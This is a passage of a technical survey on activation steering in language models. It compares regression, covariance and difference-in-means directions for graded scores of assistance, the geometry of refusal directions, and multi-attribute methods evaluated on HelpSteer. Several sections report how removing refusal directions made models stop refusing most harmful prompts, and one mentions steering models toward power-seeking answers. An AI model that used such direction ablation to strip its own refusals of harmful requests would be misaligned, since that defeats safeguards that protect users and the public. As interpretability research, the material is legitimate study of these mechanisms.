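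An ordinal regression uses only the order of the levels, so changing the top level's label from 3 to 4, as in the worked example, would not change the fit. The regression still needs a ridge penalty when there are many coordinates. If the levels are perfectly separable, as they are in the example, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so there is no finite solution without a penalty.

Ordinal regression also assumes that one direction fits every step on the scale. If moving from a bare to an explained refusal changes the activations differently from moving from partial to full compliance, flexible thresholds cannot fix this. A simple first check is to fit ordinary ridge regression with several plausible spacings between the scores and compare the resulting directions. If they differ a lot, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of spacing.

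### Predicting a score and steering toward it

A direction that predicts a score well can work poorly for steering. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues drew attention to a similar problem in brain imaging. The weights that best extract a signal from many sensors do not show the signal's "pattern", their term for how it appears across those sensors.

Suppose the first activation coordinate is the sum of assistance and a topic signal, and the second is the topic signal alone. Assistance and topic can each be 0 or 1, independently. The four activations are then $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ without assistance, and $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ with it. The best prediction of assistance is the first coordinate minus the second, so the weight vector is $(1, -1)$. The second weight is nonzero only because it cancels the topic signal in the first coordinate, since assistance does not affect the second coordinate.

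Adding this weight vector to $(0,0)$ gives $(1,-1)$, which corresponds to an assistance of 2 and a topic value of −1. No response in the data has a topic value below 0. Adding the covariance direction, $(1,0)$, instead gives $(1,0)$, the activation of a response that helps and has the same topic.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes the same argument about image classifiers. According to its abstract, classifier weights can diverge from a concept's true direction because they also respond to unrelated "distractor" signals, and pattern-based vectors are more accurate.

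The covariance direction has the opposite weakness. It ignores distractors that are unrelated to the score, but it includes everything that rises or falls with the score. In the first example it was $(5, 3)$, so steering along it would make responses longer as well as more helpful, and the weight vector $(1, 0)$ would be the better choice. For least squares, the two vectors are related by

$$c = \Sigma\, w$$

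where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. They point the same way only in special cases, such as when every coordinate varies equally and independently.

Balancing the data can correct the covariance direction. Adding two responses to the first example, a long refusal at $(0, 2)$ and a short full answer at $(3, 0)$, removes the correlation between length and score and changes the covariance direction from $(5, 3)$ to $(1, 0)$. For steering, it therefore makes sense to balance the data for length and danger and use the covariance direction, keeping the weight vector for prediction.

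Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, give a more general reason not to steer with weights. A weight vector converts an activation into a score, so they describe adding it to an activation as a type mismatch. For example, if one coordinate were recorded in units that made its values ten times larger, its least-squares weight would become ten times smaller. Adding the same multiple of the weight vector would then move that coordinate only a hundredth as far as before, relative to its usual range. A difference between activations would grow with the values, so adding it would have the same effect as before.

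Their alternative, dual steering, changes the model's final activation, from which the model computes next-token probabilities. It represents this activation as the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. It then adds the probe's weight vector to this average and finds the activation that corresponds to the result. They prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, the one that changes the output probabilities least can always be obtained this way. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else in those probabilities, dual steering does the least damage to unrelated features of the output.

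In one example, Park and colleagues steered a small Gemma model from base verbs such as "maintain" toward third-person forms such as "maintains". Ordinary steering with the probe's weights shifted a good deal of probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it directly from one verb form to the other. The theorem does not directly apply to degree of assistance, because it covers two-valued concepts and the final activation, whereas assistance depends on a whole response and most steering takes place in middle layers. The warning about adding weights to activations still seems relevant to steering assistance.

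Researchers use both kinds of vector. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) lists the mean difference and the weights of a logistic regression, which predicts a two-valued label, as alternative steering vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an existing method that uses linear probes to find the attention heads (separate units within an attention step) that best predict whether an answer is true, then steers those heads along the mean difference.

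The length of the steering vector must also be chosen, since a direction has no natural step size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) multiplies normalized logistic-regression weights by the gap between the two groups' average projections, so a steering strength of 1 moves an activation by that gap. For graded scores, dividing the covariance direction by the variance of the scores gives the average change in activation per point of score, which is $(1, 0.6)$ in the first example. A strength of 2 would then correspond to two points on the scale, but only a test on new responses could show whether assistance rises by that much.

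Even a very accurate prediction from activations does not show that a model uses the information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, tested models that accept images on tasks with ordered answers, such as age groups and stages of eye disease. In the best case, linear probes on the activations ranked images with a rank correlation of 0.938, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Yet the models' answers were 16 to 77 percentage points less accurate than the probes.

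To explain the gap, they measured how much of each probe's direction lies in the part of the activation space that directly affects the digits the model can answer with. The share was about 1% by squared length. This is weaker evidence than the gap in accuracy, because that part of the space has only five to eight dimensions out of thousands, and a random direction would typically have an even smaller share. A probe for assistance could likewise rank responses well while having little influence on what the model writes next.

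### What studies with graded scores have found

Three arXiv searches in 2026 found no study that regresses a model's activations onto graded scores for the helpfulness or harm of its responses. The closest is *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), which aimed to stop Qwen models from refusing or deflecting questions about Chinese politics. A judge model rated five responses to each prompt on a scale from −1 (an answer) to 1 (a refusal). The prompt's refusal score was the average of these ratings, weighted toward the more probable responses.

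This score measures how consistently a prompt leads to refusal, so a prompt that gets a full answer half the time and a bare refusal the other half would score about 0. The score would not distinguish this prompt from one that always gets a partial answer, unless the judge gave intermediate ratings to single answers. García-Ferrero and colleagues report that they generated the five answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and normally produces the same answer each time. In that case, intermediate scores would mostly reflect inconsistency in the judge.

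They compared four ways to compute a vector from activations at the end of the prompt. The first is the ordinary difference in means. The second adjusts this difference for the covariance $\Sigma_N$ of activations on prompts that the model answers:

$$v = (\Sigma_N + \lambda I)^{-1}(m_{\text{refused}} - m_{\text{answered}})$$

This has the same form as the ridge solution and gives less weight to directions in which ordinary prompts vary a lot. The third method weights prompts by their refusal scores and measures activations relative to those of neutral prompts. The fourth combines both changes. The table shows the results for an 80-billion-parameter model. Without steering, the model refused 92% of the political prompts and 99% of the harmful ones. The aim was to lower the refusal rate on political prompts while keeping it high on harmful ones.

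| Method | Political, narrow data | Harmful, narrow data | Political, broad data | Harmful, broad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 33% | 81% | 59% | 92% |
| Covariance adjustment | 27% | 82% | 67% | 87% |
| Score weighting | 55% | 91% | 34% | 84% |
| Both | 47% | 90% | 24% | 99% |

The narrow data contain only prompts about China, while the broad data add mathematics, programming and general conversation. Score weighting did worse at removing political refusals with the narrow data and much better with the broad data. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the narrow data had too few neutral prompts for a reliable reference point. The settings could also explain part of the difference, because an automatic search chose more layers and lower strengths for the two methods with score weighting than for the other two. On two 4-billion-parameter models, the combined method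 also lowered refusals of harmful prompts, to 78% and 55%.

At the best layer, projections onto the combined vector had a correlation of 0.835 with the refusal scores. The data consist largely of sensitive prompts that the model refuses and ordinary ones that it answers, so a direction that separated those two groups but ordered the prompts in between at random could also achieve a high correlation. The correlation among the intermediate prompts alone would be more informative.

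In their personality study, Frising and Balcells tested the method on graded scores. Their directions separated adjectives associated with high and low values of each trait, even though the regressions had used no such adjectives. Steering was less successful. When the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself, steering along the extraversion direction changed its choices, most reliably when the direction was computed from activations averaged over the prompt. The choices changed in steps at unevenly spaced steering strengths, as expected when the model can only pick whole statements. In open-ended text, steering had a limited effect that context in the prompt could easily override, and strengths beyond about 0.4 produced gibberish. If directions for assistance behave similarly, we could infer little from good predictions and successful multiple-choice tests about whether steering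 changes the help in a full response.

Hsu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between regression and contrast. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to questionnaires covering 16 psychological scales. For each scale, they fitted a ridge regression from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's activations to the students' scores, chose the penalty by five-fold cross-validation and normalized the weights. They then steered the model along each resulting direction and recorded how its expected answers changed on every scale. If the directions capture human psychology, steering toward loneliness should also raise the model's negative emotion scores, because the two tend to occur together in people.

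Steering with the regression directions produced a pattern of effects that had a correlation of 0.28 ($p = 0.009$) with the pattern of correlations in the human data, after effects that applied to all scales alike were removed. For contrastive directions, computed as differences in means, the correlation was 0.14 ($p = 0.216$).

The two runs do not show which method is better. The regression run compared 16 scales (120 pairs), while the contrastive run compared only the nine scales with sufficiently reliable directions (36 pairs), which makes statistical significance harder to reach whatever the method. Even if all the pairs were independent, which they are not, the gap between 0.28 and 0.14 would be smaller than its standard error. The activations also came from different sources. The contrastive directions used text that the model generated after prompts with extreme answers on one scale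 and random answers on the others, whereas the regression used the students' real scores. A separate regression run on the same model gave a weaker result, and Hsu and colleagues describe the steering experiments as exploratory.

A fairer comparison for assistance would compute the weight vector, the covariance direction and the difference in means from the same scored responses at the same layer. The steering strengths would be set so that all three reduce the text's fluency equally, and raters would score how much each steered response helps.

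## Checking whether the levels fall along one line

A weight vector, a covariance direction and a difference in means can each be used to turn a response into a single number. Using that number to measure degree of assistance assumes that responses at each level project further along the direction than those at the level below, and that the levels are far enough apart to distinguish. None of these methods guarantees either condition, but researchers can check both on responses not used to fit the direction.

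### Projecting the middle levels

The test begins with the two extremes. The researcher computes the difference in means $r$ from bare refusals and full compliance alone, then projects the other levels onto it. If $m_1$ is the average activation for bare refusals and $m_k$ the average for level $k$, the position of level $k$ is

$$t_k = \frac{(m_k - m_1)\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

This scale puts bare refusals at 0 and full compliance at 1. Both values hold by construction for the responses used to fit the direction, so it is better to calculate all the positions on new requests. The middle levels can fall anywhere, including below 0 or above 1.

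The table shows invented results for five levels. The last column gives the chance that a random response from one level projects further than a random response from the level below, assuming positions within each level are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If two levels overlapped completely, this chance would be 50%.

| Level | Mean position | Gap from the level below | Chance of correct order |
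|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | | |
| Explained refusal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 76% |
| Safe completion | 0.15 | 0.05 | 64% |
| Partial compliance | 0.85 | 0.70 | almost 100% |
| Full compliance | 1.0 | 0.15 | 86% |

The means are in the right order, so their rank correlation with the levels is 1, and the ordinary correlation is 0.93. Yet 70% of the distance lies between safe completions and partial compliance, so the direction mainly separates refusing from answering. A direction that only separated these two, with means of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, would still have an ordinary correlation of 0.87. Researchers therefore need to report the gaps and the overlap as well as a correlation.

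The gaps between levels can be unequal, because assistance scales have no natural spacing, but a gap that is small compared with the spread within each level is a problem. Averages can also look graded when the individual projections jump between two values. If half the partially compliant responses project to 0 and half to 1, their average is 0.5, although no response is near the middle. A histogram for each level would show this.

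A level can even land in the middle without having anything to do with the direction. Imagine that the average activations of three groups form an equilateral triangle, so that no group lies between the other two. The third corner still projects to exactly 0.5 on the line through the others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, all five levels could be equally far from one another, and all three middle levels would then land at 0.5. It therefore helps to measure how far each level lies from the line:

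$$d_k = \frac{\lVert (m_k - m_1) - t_k\, r\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

A level on the line has $d_k = 0$, while the third corner of the triangle has $d_k \approx 0.87$. Measured values will be above zero because of sampling noise. For example, if each of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation equal to 2% of the length of $r$, the average of 50 responses will typically be about 0.18 from its true position, on the same scale as $d_k$. Splitting each level's responses in half and comparing the two averages gives an estimate of this noise.

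### Fitting a direction within refusals

A position of 0.10 for explained refusals could mean that their activations barely differ from those of bare refusals. It could also mean that they differ a lot in some other direction. If the step from bare to explained refusals has length $\ell$, as a fraction of the length of $r$, and makes an angle $\theta$ with $r$, then

$$t = \ell \cos\theta$$

A step of length 0.1 along $r$ has a projection of 0.10 onto $r$, and so does a step of length 0.5 whose cosine with $r$ is 0.2. In the second case, the two kinds of refusal are clearly separated in the activations, but the full-range direction captures little of the difference.

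To tell these cases apart, the researcher can fit a second direction to refusals only, by subtracting the average activation for bare refusals from the average for explained ones. A cosine similarity near 1 between this direction and the full-range one would support a single line, while a low value would suggest that assistance within refusals varies along a different direction.

Intermediate cosines are hard to interpret because both directions start from the same bare refusals. Three unrelated groups at equal distances from each other would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between two sides from the same corner is 0.5. A cleaner test compares the direction from bare to explained refusals with the direction from partial to full compliance. These directions have no group in common, and their cosine would be 0 if all four groups were equally distant from each other.

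Noise also lowers the cosine similarity between directions. To see how high the similarity could be, the researcher can compute each direction twice, from separate halves of the data, and compare the two results. The researcher can then check whether full compliance scores higher than partial compliance along the refusal-only direction, and whether explained refusals score higher than bare ones along a direction fitted only to full and partial compliance.

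### How many directions refusal has

The three studies in this part, all on types of refusal, give some idea of what these tests might find. They vary the reason for refusing or the setting, and mostly score each response as a refusal or not, so they can't show whether levels of assistance fall along a line.

Work on refusal in 2024 suggested that a single direction was enough to control it. In February 2026, Joad and colleagues challenged this with directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance. The categories include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests too incomplete to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. They derived each direction from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 benign ones.

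On Gemma 2 9B, directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. But ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of benign prompts. As with the triangle, sharing that pool could produce a cosine of about 0.5 even if the categories had nothing else in common, so these cosines are weak evidence that the categories share a refusal component.

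An appendix compares two directions that have no group of prompts in common. One separates harmful prompts that the model refused from harmful prompts that it answered, and the other does the same for harmless prompts. Their cosine was only about 0.28. It should be much higher if both directions mainly represent withholding assistance, although differences in topic between the unmatched groups may have lowered it.

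The steering results look more uniform. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. At the strengths they report, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, ten of the eleven directions raised both rates to at least 85%. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised them to 65% and 70% on Llama and barely changed them on Qwen. The directions can't differ much when a model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues describe a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

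The effects of removing the directions varied much more. This table shows the share of normally refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single category's direction, range over eleven | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| A direction from prompts mixed across all eleven | 81% | 70% | 87% |

A simple model shows how directions with different geometry could produce this pattern. Let each category's direction contain a shared refusal component $u$ and a component $v_i$ of its own, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another:

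$$\hat r_i = \sqrt{0.5}\,u + \sqrt{0.5}\,v_i$$

Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5. Adding any of them with strength $\alpha$ moves the activation by $0.71\alpha$ along $u$. If the model refuses whenever the activation is far enough along $u$, adding any of the directions can cause refusal, while the $v_i$ affect only the content of the refusal. Removing one direction leaves 71% of the length of $u$. Averaging eleven directions shrinks the separate components relative to the shared one, so the average has a cosine of 0.96 with $u$, and removing it leaves only 29% of the length of $u$.

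Joad and colleagues' explanation is similar. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary, and found a small set of features that recur across categories and many that are specific to one or a few. However, the paper's text describes refusals of safety prompts collapsing after the safety direction is removed, which is hard to reconcile with the 2–14% that this direction achieved on the mixed test set.

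The evidence that the directions change how models refuse is strongest for Gemma. A judge model classified 25 steered responses per direction. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's responses cited a lack of capability, but 48% of Llama's, the largest group, cited safety. A direction from bare to explained refusals could similarly act mainly through a shared refusal component at high strengths.

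Son and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. This is better evidence of a shared component, because each type of refusal had its own answerable controls. Even if the two sets of controls had the same average activation, the directions for unrelated refusals would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

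The two directions were still not interchangeable. Classifiers trained to separate safety refusals from their controls were 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals and their controls. Classifiers trained on the knowledge set were only 58–63% accurate on the safety set, where guessing would give 50%. Likewise, a direction fitted within refusals could fail to rank partial and full answers even if one fitted on those answers ranked refusals correctly, which is a reason to test both.

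### Steering with several directions

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They counted a set of directions as sufficient if adding it induced refusal, removing it suppressed refusal, and further directions brought little improvement. Only coherent responses counted as successes. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

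For safety refusals, they compared 200 harmful prompts with 200 harmless ones. One direction was enough to switch refusal on and off in both models, which agrees with the 2024 result. Three ways of computing that direction worked about equally well on Qwen, and two of them worked on Llama. This fits earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several independent directions that control refusal. One direction can be enough even if many others also work, so the apparent dispute is partly between answers to different questions.

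Their second contrast, which pairs a refusal with an affirmative answer to the same harmless question, is closer to the kind needed for assistance. On Llama, adding directions beyond the third brought little improvement, but removing all five did not stop the model from refusing when a prompt told it to. On Qwen, removing them changed refusals but also made much of the text incoherent.

This doesn't show that such refusals need six or more directions. Wang and colleagues read activations at the last token of each question and response, so the directions may represent a finished refusal better than the process that leads to one. The safety directions came from prompts without responses, so differences in the data could explain some of the contrast between the two kinds of refusal.

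The study also came close to measuring degree. The instructions for generating its data specify a scoring rubric with a middle level for partial refusal, but the judge prompt includes only the descriptions of the two ends and limits the answers to "yes", "no" or "invalid". Keeping the middle level would show whether adding more directions makes partial refusals easier to produce.

### Finer distinctions in reasoning

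A direction that separates two broad groups can be much worse at separating the categories within them. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Its dataset contains 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces that an earlier dataset had labeled harmful or partly harmful. A language model, guided by human-labeled examples, assigned each sentence one of 16 labels, such as noting a risk, outlining the steps of a harmful task or supplying technical details.

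Methods that read activations had macro F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful from safe sentences, and about 0.25 to 0.50 with all 16 labels. Macro F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the labels and has a maximum of 1. Some decline is inevitable, since choosing among 16 labels is harder than choosing between two. Even so, a good score on the two broad groups is weak evidence that a method can make the finer distinctions.

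Kakkar and colleagues also found that the directions for several pairs of behaviors were nearly perpendicular. This is close to the default for differences in means. If 16 groups are equally far apart and each direction compares one group with all the others, any two directions have a cosine of −1/15, or about −0.07.

The labels describe types of reasoning and have no overall order, but a few could help test for degree of assistance. Outlining the steps of a task usually gives less help than supplying the technical details, so one could project both kinds of sentence onto a direction fitted to bare refusals and full compliance.

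### Order along a line

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) gives direct evidence that language models can represent some ordered properties along a line. Singh trained one-layer models on a hidden ordering of 10, 15 or 20 items. The training data compared only neighboring items, but the models learned to compare distant ones too. With 15 items, the items' positions along the main axis of variation in the model's item vectors correlated at 0.96 with their true ranks.

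Singh explains this with a proof about an idealized model. The model assumes that a fixed direction determines each item's score, that neighboring scores must differ by at least some margin, and that training favors short vectors. Any part of a vector at right angles to that direction adds length without changing the score, so the best solution puts all the items on one line. It also spaces them equally, because gaps wider than the margin would make the vectors longer.

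The trained models differed from this ideal in that the items at the ends were further apart and those in the middle were closer together. If levels of assistance behaved the same way, they would be in the right order but unevenly spaced. In the invented table, by contrast, the largest gap is in the middle.

The evidence was weaker in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The positions of the digits 0 to 9 correlated with their order at about 0.81, but only along the second axis of variation. For the months, the correlation was 0.41, which could easily be chance with twelve points, though Singh notes that months repeat in a cycle and so should not form a straight line anyway. Directions fitted to digits, months and words for size were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines between −0.2 and 0.2.

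These results concern ordered words and items, and Singh did not test whether changing the activations changes the model's behavior. They make a graded direction for assistance plausible, but they also suggest that each kind of order may have its own direction. The direction for more or less help with medical questions might differ from the one for chemistry questions, so results of the projection test should be reported separately for each subject.

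### Curved paths

The levels could also be in order along a curve. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that steering in a straight line can push activations into regions where the model's activations do not normally occur. They trained neural networks to model the surface on which activations lie, then divided the length of the shortest path along that surface by the straight-line distance. The ratio should be close to 1 for a flat surface, but it was much higher for many pairs of activations, and the amount of distortion varied between behaviors. Some of the distortion may come from the networks, because the method assigns longer distances wherever their outputs differ.

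Their steering method expands each activation to include products of its coordinates, which can make a curve straighter. It finds the main axes of variation in the expanded space, steers along the difference in means there, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. The size and direction of the change therefore depend on the starting activation.

The results are mixed. On multiple-choice questions about four behaviors, such as seeking power, curved steering had a larger effect than straight steering in seven of eight comparisons across two small models. For example, it raised one model's probability of choosing the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. On open-ended text, which is closer to what a test of assistance requires, straight steering did better in four of eight comparisons and curved steering in three, with one tie.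 Straight steering raised the smaller model's rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for curved steering.

Raval and colleagues did not test refusal or ordered levels. Each of their contrasts has two groups, and two averages always lie on a straight line, so a curve would only show up with intermediate levels. Suppose bare refusals average $(0,0)$, safe completions $(0.5, 0.6)$ and full compliance $(1,0)$. Safe completions then project to 0.5 on the line from bare refusal to full compliance, but they lie 0.6 away from it. Steering halfway from a bare refusal to full compliance gives $(0.5, 0)$, which may not correspond to any normal response.

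A researcher who finds this bend could steer one level at a time, using $(0.5, 0.6)$ to move from bare refusals to safe completions and $(0.5, -0.6)$ to move from there to full compliance. Both vectors are ordinary differences in means.

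## Extracting several attributes at once

Even if the levels of assistance fall along a line, moving along it may change several attributes at once. A response can become more helpful by being longer, more correct or more dangerous, and a single helpfulness score doesn't show which of these changed. Researchers need a separate rating for each attribute to tell them apart.

### HelpSteer's five ratings

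The HelpSteer dataset has ratings of this kind for 37,120 prompt-response pairs. Contractors rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), their guidelines defined every level. Verbosity measures length, not quality, so a 4 is no better than a 0.

*HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a later dataset, includes a rubric for the helpfulness levels. A 4 is completely in line with what the user wanted, a 2 is partially helpful but misses the overall goal, a 1 is usable in a small way and a 0 is useless. This is close to a scale of assistance, but none of the five attributes covers danger, so a complete answer to a harmful request could get top marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A researcher studying risky requests would need to add a rating for danger.

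### MAT-Steer and MSRS

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, designed MAT-Steer for attributes that conflict. One of their examples is a question about how immigration has harmed the job market. A model steered only toward helpfulness may accept the premise, while one steered only away from bias may decline to answer. MAT-Steer learns a vector $\theta_t$ for each attribute $t$, and a gate $G_t$ that controls how much of the vector to add at each token:

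$$x' = x + \sum_t G_t(x)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(x) = \sigma(w_t \cdot x + b_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in ordinal regression, so each gate lies between 0 and 1. The method then rescales $x'$ to the length of $x$.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms. The first makes the steered activations of responses that lack an attribute resemble the activations of responses that have it, comparing whole distributions, not just averages. The second keeps the gates close to zero for responses that already have the attribute. The third pushes most of the other gates toward zero, so that few vectors act on any one token. The fourth is the sum of the squared cosines between the vectors, which discourages but does not prevent overlap. On HelpSteer prompts, Nguyen and colleagues report that MAT-Steer's responses won 67.6% of comparisons with in-context learning, which puts examples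 in the prompt, and 71.6% of comparisons with an earlier steering method.

In *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (MSRS), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each attribute a subspace, meaning a set of directions, instead of a single vector. They average the activations for each attribute's dataset, and the main axes of these averages form a shared subspace. Then, for each attribute in turn, they remove whatever lies in the shared subspace or in the subspaces of earlier attributes, and keep the main axes of what remains. Attributes that vary in more complicated ways get more axes.

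These axes are the starting point for the rows of a matrix $R$, which training then adjusts along with the other parameters in

$$x' = x + R^\top \operatorname{diag}(m(x))\,(Wx + b - Rx)$$

The term $Rx$ is the activation's current position along each axis, and $Wx + b$ is a learned target position. The weights $m(x)$, each between 0 and 1, determine how far the activation moves toward the target along each axis. Training makes the example responses more probable. Two further terms in the training objective keep $R$ close to the original axes and favor the weights for the shared axes and the attribute's own axes.

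The first step may not separate the attributes cleanly. It assigns any overlap between two attributes to the earlier one, so the result can depend on their order. The formulas also use average activations, not differences between high-rated and low-rated responses, so the shared subspace may mostly represent what all activations have in common.

### Keeping the grades

HelpSteer has five levels for each attribute, but MSRS and MAT-Steer both use them to sort responses into groups. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) report in *ORBIT* that the released MSRS code selects responses with helpfulness above 2, coherence above 3 and verbosity below 2. When they reran MAT-Steer on HelpSteer, they used 500 positive and 500 negative examples per attribute. The helpfulness cutoff groups partially helpful responses with useless ones, and scores of 3 with scores of 4, which removes distinctions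 that a direction for degree of assistance needs.

A multi-output regression can keep all the levels. Let $Y$ be the matrix of centered ratings, with one column per attribute. Putting $Y$ in place of the single score $y$ in the ridge formula predicts all the ratings at once. This doesn't separate the attributes any better than fitting them one at a time, because each column of the result is identical to the weight vector from a separate regression with the same penalty. The more useful version runs in the opposite direction and predicts the centered activations $X$ from the ratings:

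$$A = (Y^\top Y)^{-1} Y^\top X$$

Each row of $A$ is the average change in activation when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same. With only one attribute, the row is the covariance direction divided by the variance of the scores. A ridge penalty is unnecessary if there are many more responses than attributes and no rating is determined by the others.

In the earlier example, four responses had activations $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$, and helpfulness scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The covariance direction was $(5,3)$, which has a large length component. If raters also score the responses' length as 0, 1, 1 and 2, the two rows of $A$ are $(1,0)$ for helpfulness and $(0,1)$ for length. This removes length from the helpfulness direction without discarding any grades.

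The estimates become noisier when the ratings are correlated. If two ratings have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimates is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be with uncorrelated ratings. In this example $\rho^2 = 0.9$, so the variance is ten times as large. Balancing the data for length would reduce the variance.

It makes sense to include ratings of danger and length, to hold them constant, because the researcher is not trying to measure either. But a response often helps more because it is more correct, so holding correctness constant would remove part of the assistance.

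### The cost of removing overlap

A researcher who already has a vector for each attribute can remove the overlap afterwards, as ALTSTEER does with its two vectors. Suppose the direction for helpfulness is $u_h = (1, 0)$ and the direction for verbosity is $u_v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6. Removing verbosity from helpfulness gives

$$u_h - (u_h \cdot u_v)\,u_v = (1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

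This vector is at right angles to verbosity, but adding it moves an activation only 0.64 along the helpfulness direction, or 64% of the original movement. If the cosine between the two directions is $c$, a share $1 - c^2$ remains. Dividing the vector by 0.64 gives $(1, -0.75)$, which restores the full movement but has length 1.25, so it disturbs the activation more. With a cosine of 0.87, only 24% of the movement would remain, and restoring all of it would take a vector about twice as long as the original.

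Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on why the vectors overlap. Removing verbosity corrects a flaw in the data if the helpful examples happened to be longer, but it removes some of the help if users needed the extra detail. The cosine is 0.6 in both cases, so the researcher has to read the responses to tell which is true.

### K-Steering and ORBIT

K-Steering doesn't compute a fixed vector for each attribute. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes training one non-linear classifier to recognize all the attributes from an activation. While the model writes, the method calculates how a small change to the activation would affect the classifier's output, then moves the activation toward the chosen attributes or away from unwanted ones. If $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is a loss that falls as the classifier detects more of the target attributes, one step is

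$$x' = x - \alpha \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)$$

For a linear classifier, the gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is always a combination of its weight vectors. The direction can change with the activation if the classifier is non-linear, which could help if the levels of assistance lie along a curve. But, as with regression weights, the direction that best changes the prediction may not be the one that best changes the text. K-Steering would be fairly easy to adapt to graded scores by training the network to predict ratings and making $\mathcal{L}$ the squared difference between the predicted rating and a target.

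Ghasemi and colleagues developed ORBIT, which needs no training, because vectors for different attributes can interfere when added together. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, so each partly cancelled the other. Vectors also differ in length, and the longest can dominate the sum.

For each attribute $k$, ORBIT takes the difference in means, scaled to length 1, as the main axis $b_k$. It adds a second axis for the largest remaining variation among the paired differences. The axes for all attributes span a joint subspace, and ORBIT changes only $x_{\text{in}}$, the part of the activation inside it. The rest, $x_\perp$, stays the same. At each token, the method computes

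$$g_k = \max(0,\, -x \cdot b_k), \qquad r = \sum_k g_k\, b_k, \qquad x' = x_\perp + \lVert x_{\text{in}} \rVert \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

An attribute contributes to the target $r$ only if the activation $x_{\text{in}}$ points away from that attribute's direction. If no attribute contributes, ORBIT leaves $x_{\text{in}}$ unchanged. Otherwise, it rotates $x_{\text{in}}$ to point along $r$ without changing its length.

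Suppose the subspace has one axis for helpfulness and a perpendicular one for concision, and the activation is at $(-3, 4)$. Only helpfulness needs correcting, so the target direction is $(1, 0)$ and the rotation moves the activation to $(5, 0)$. This removes all 4 units of concision, which needed no correction, though later layers may restore some of it. In the published setup, the rotation always goes all the way to the target, so its strength can't be adjusted. An optional extra shift can be larger or smaller, but the rotation alone is better suited to switching an attribute on than to setting its degree.

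ORBIT can raise one attribute while lowering another, which would be useful for making responses more helpful but less dangerous. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered toward a casual tone and away from an expert one, the casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 out of 10 and the expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4. Coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100.

### Two sets of results on HelpSteer

Jiang et al. and Ghasemi et al. both steered Llama 3 8B toward more helpful, more coherent and less verbose responses. Both used GPT-4o to rate the responses from 0 to 4, but they reached different conclusions about MAT-Steer and MSRS.

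| Method | Source of results | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Jiang and colleagues | 3.76 | 3.41 | 2.33 |
| MAT-Steer | Jiang and colleagues | 3.84 | 3.63 | 2.29 |
| MSRS | Jiang and colleagues | 3.89 | 3.96 | 2.04 |
| No steering | Ghasemi and colleagues | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | Ghasemi and colleagues | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
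| MSRS | Ghasemi and colleagues | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| ORBIT | Ghasemi and colleagues | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

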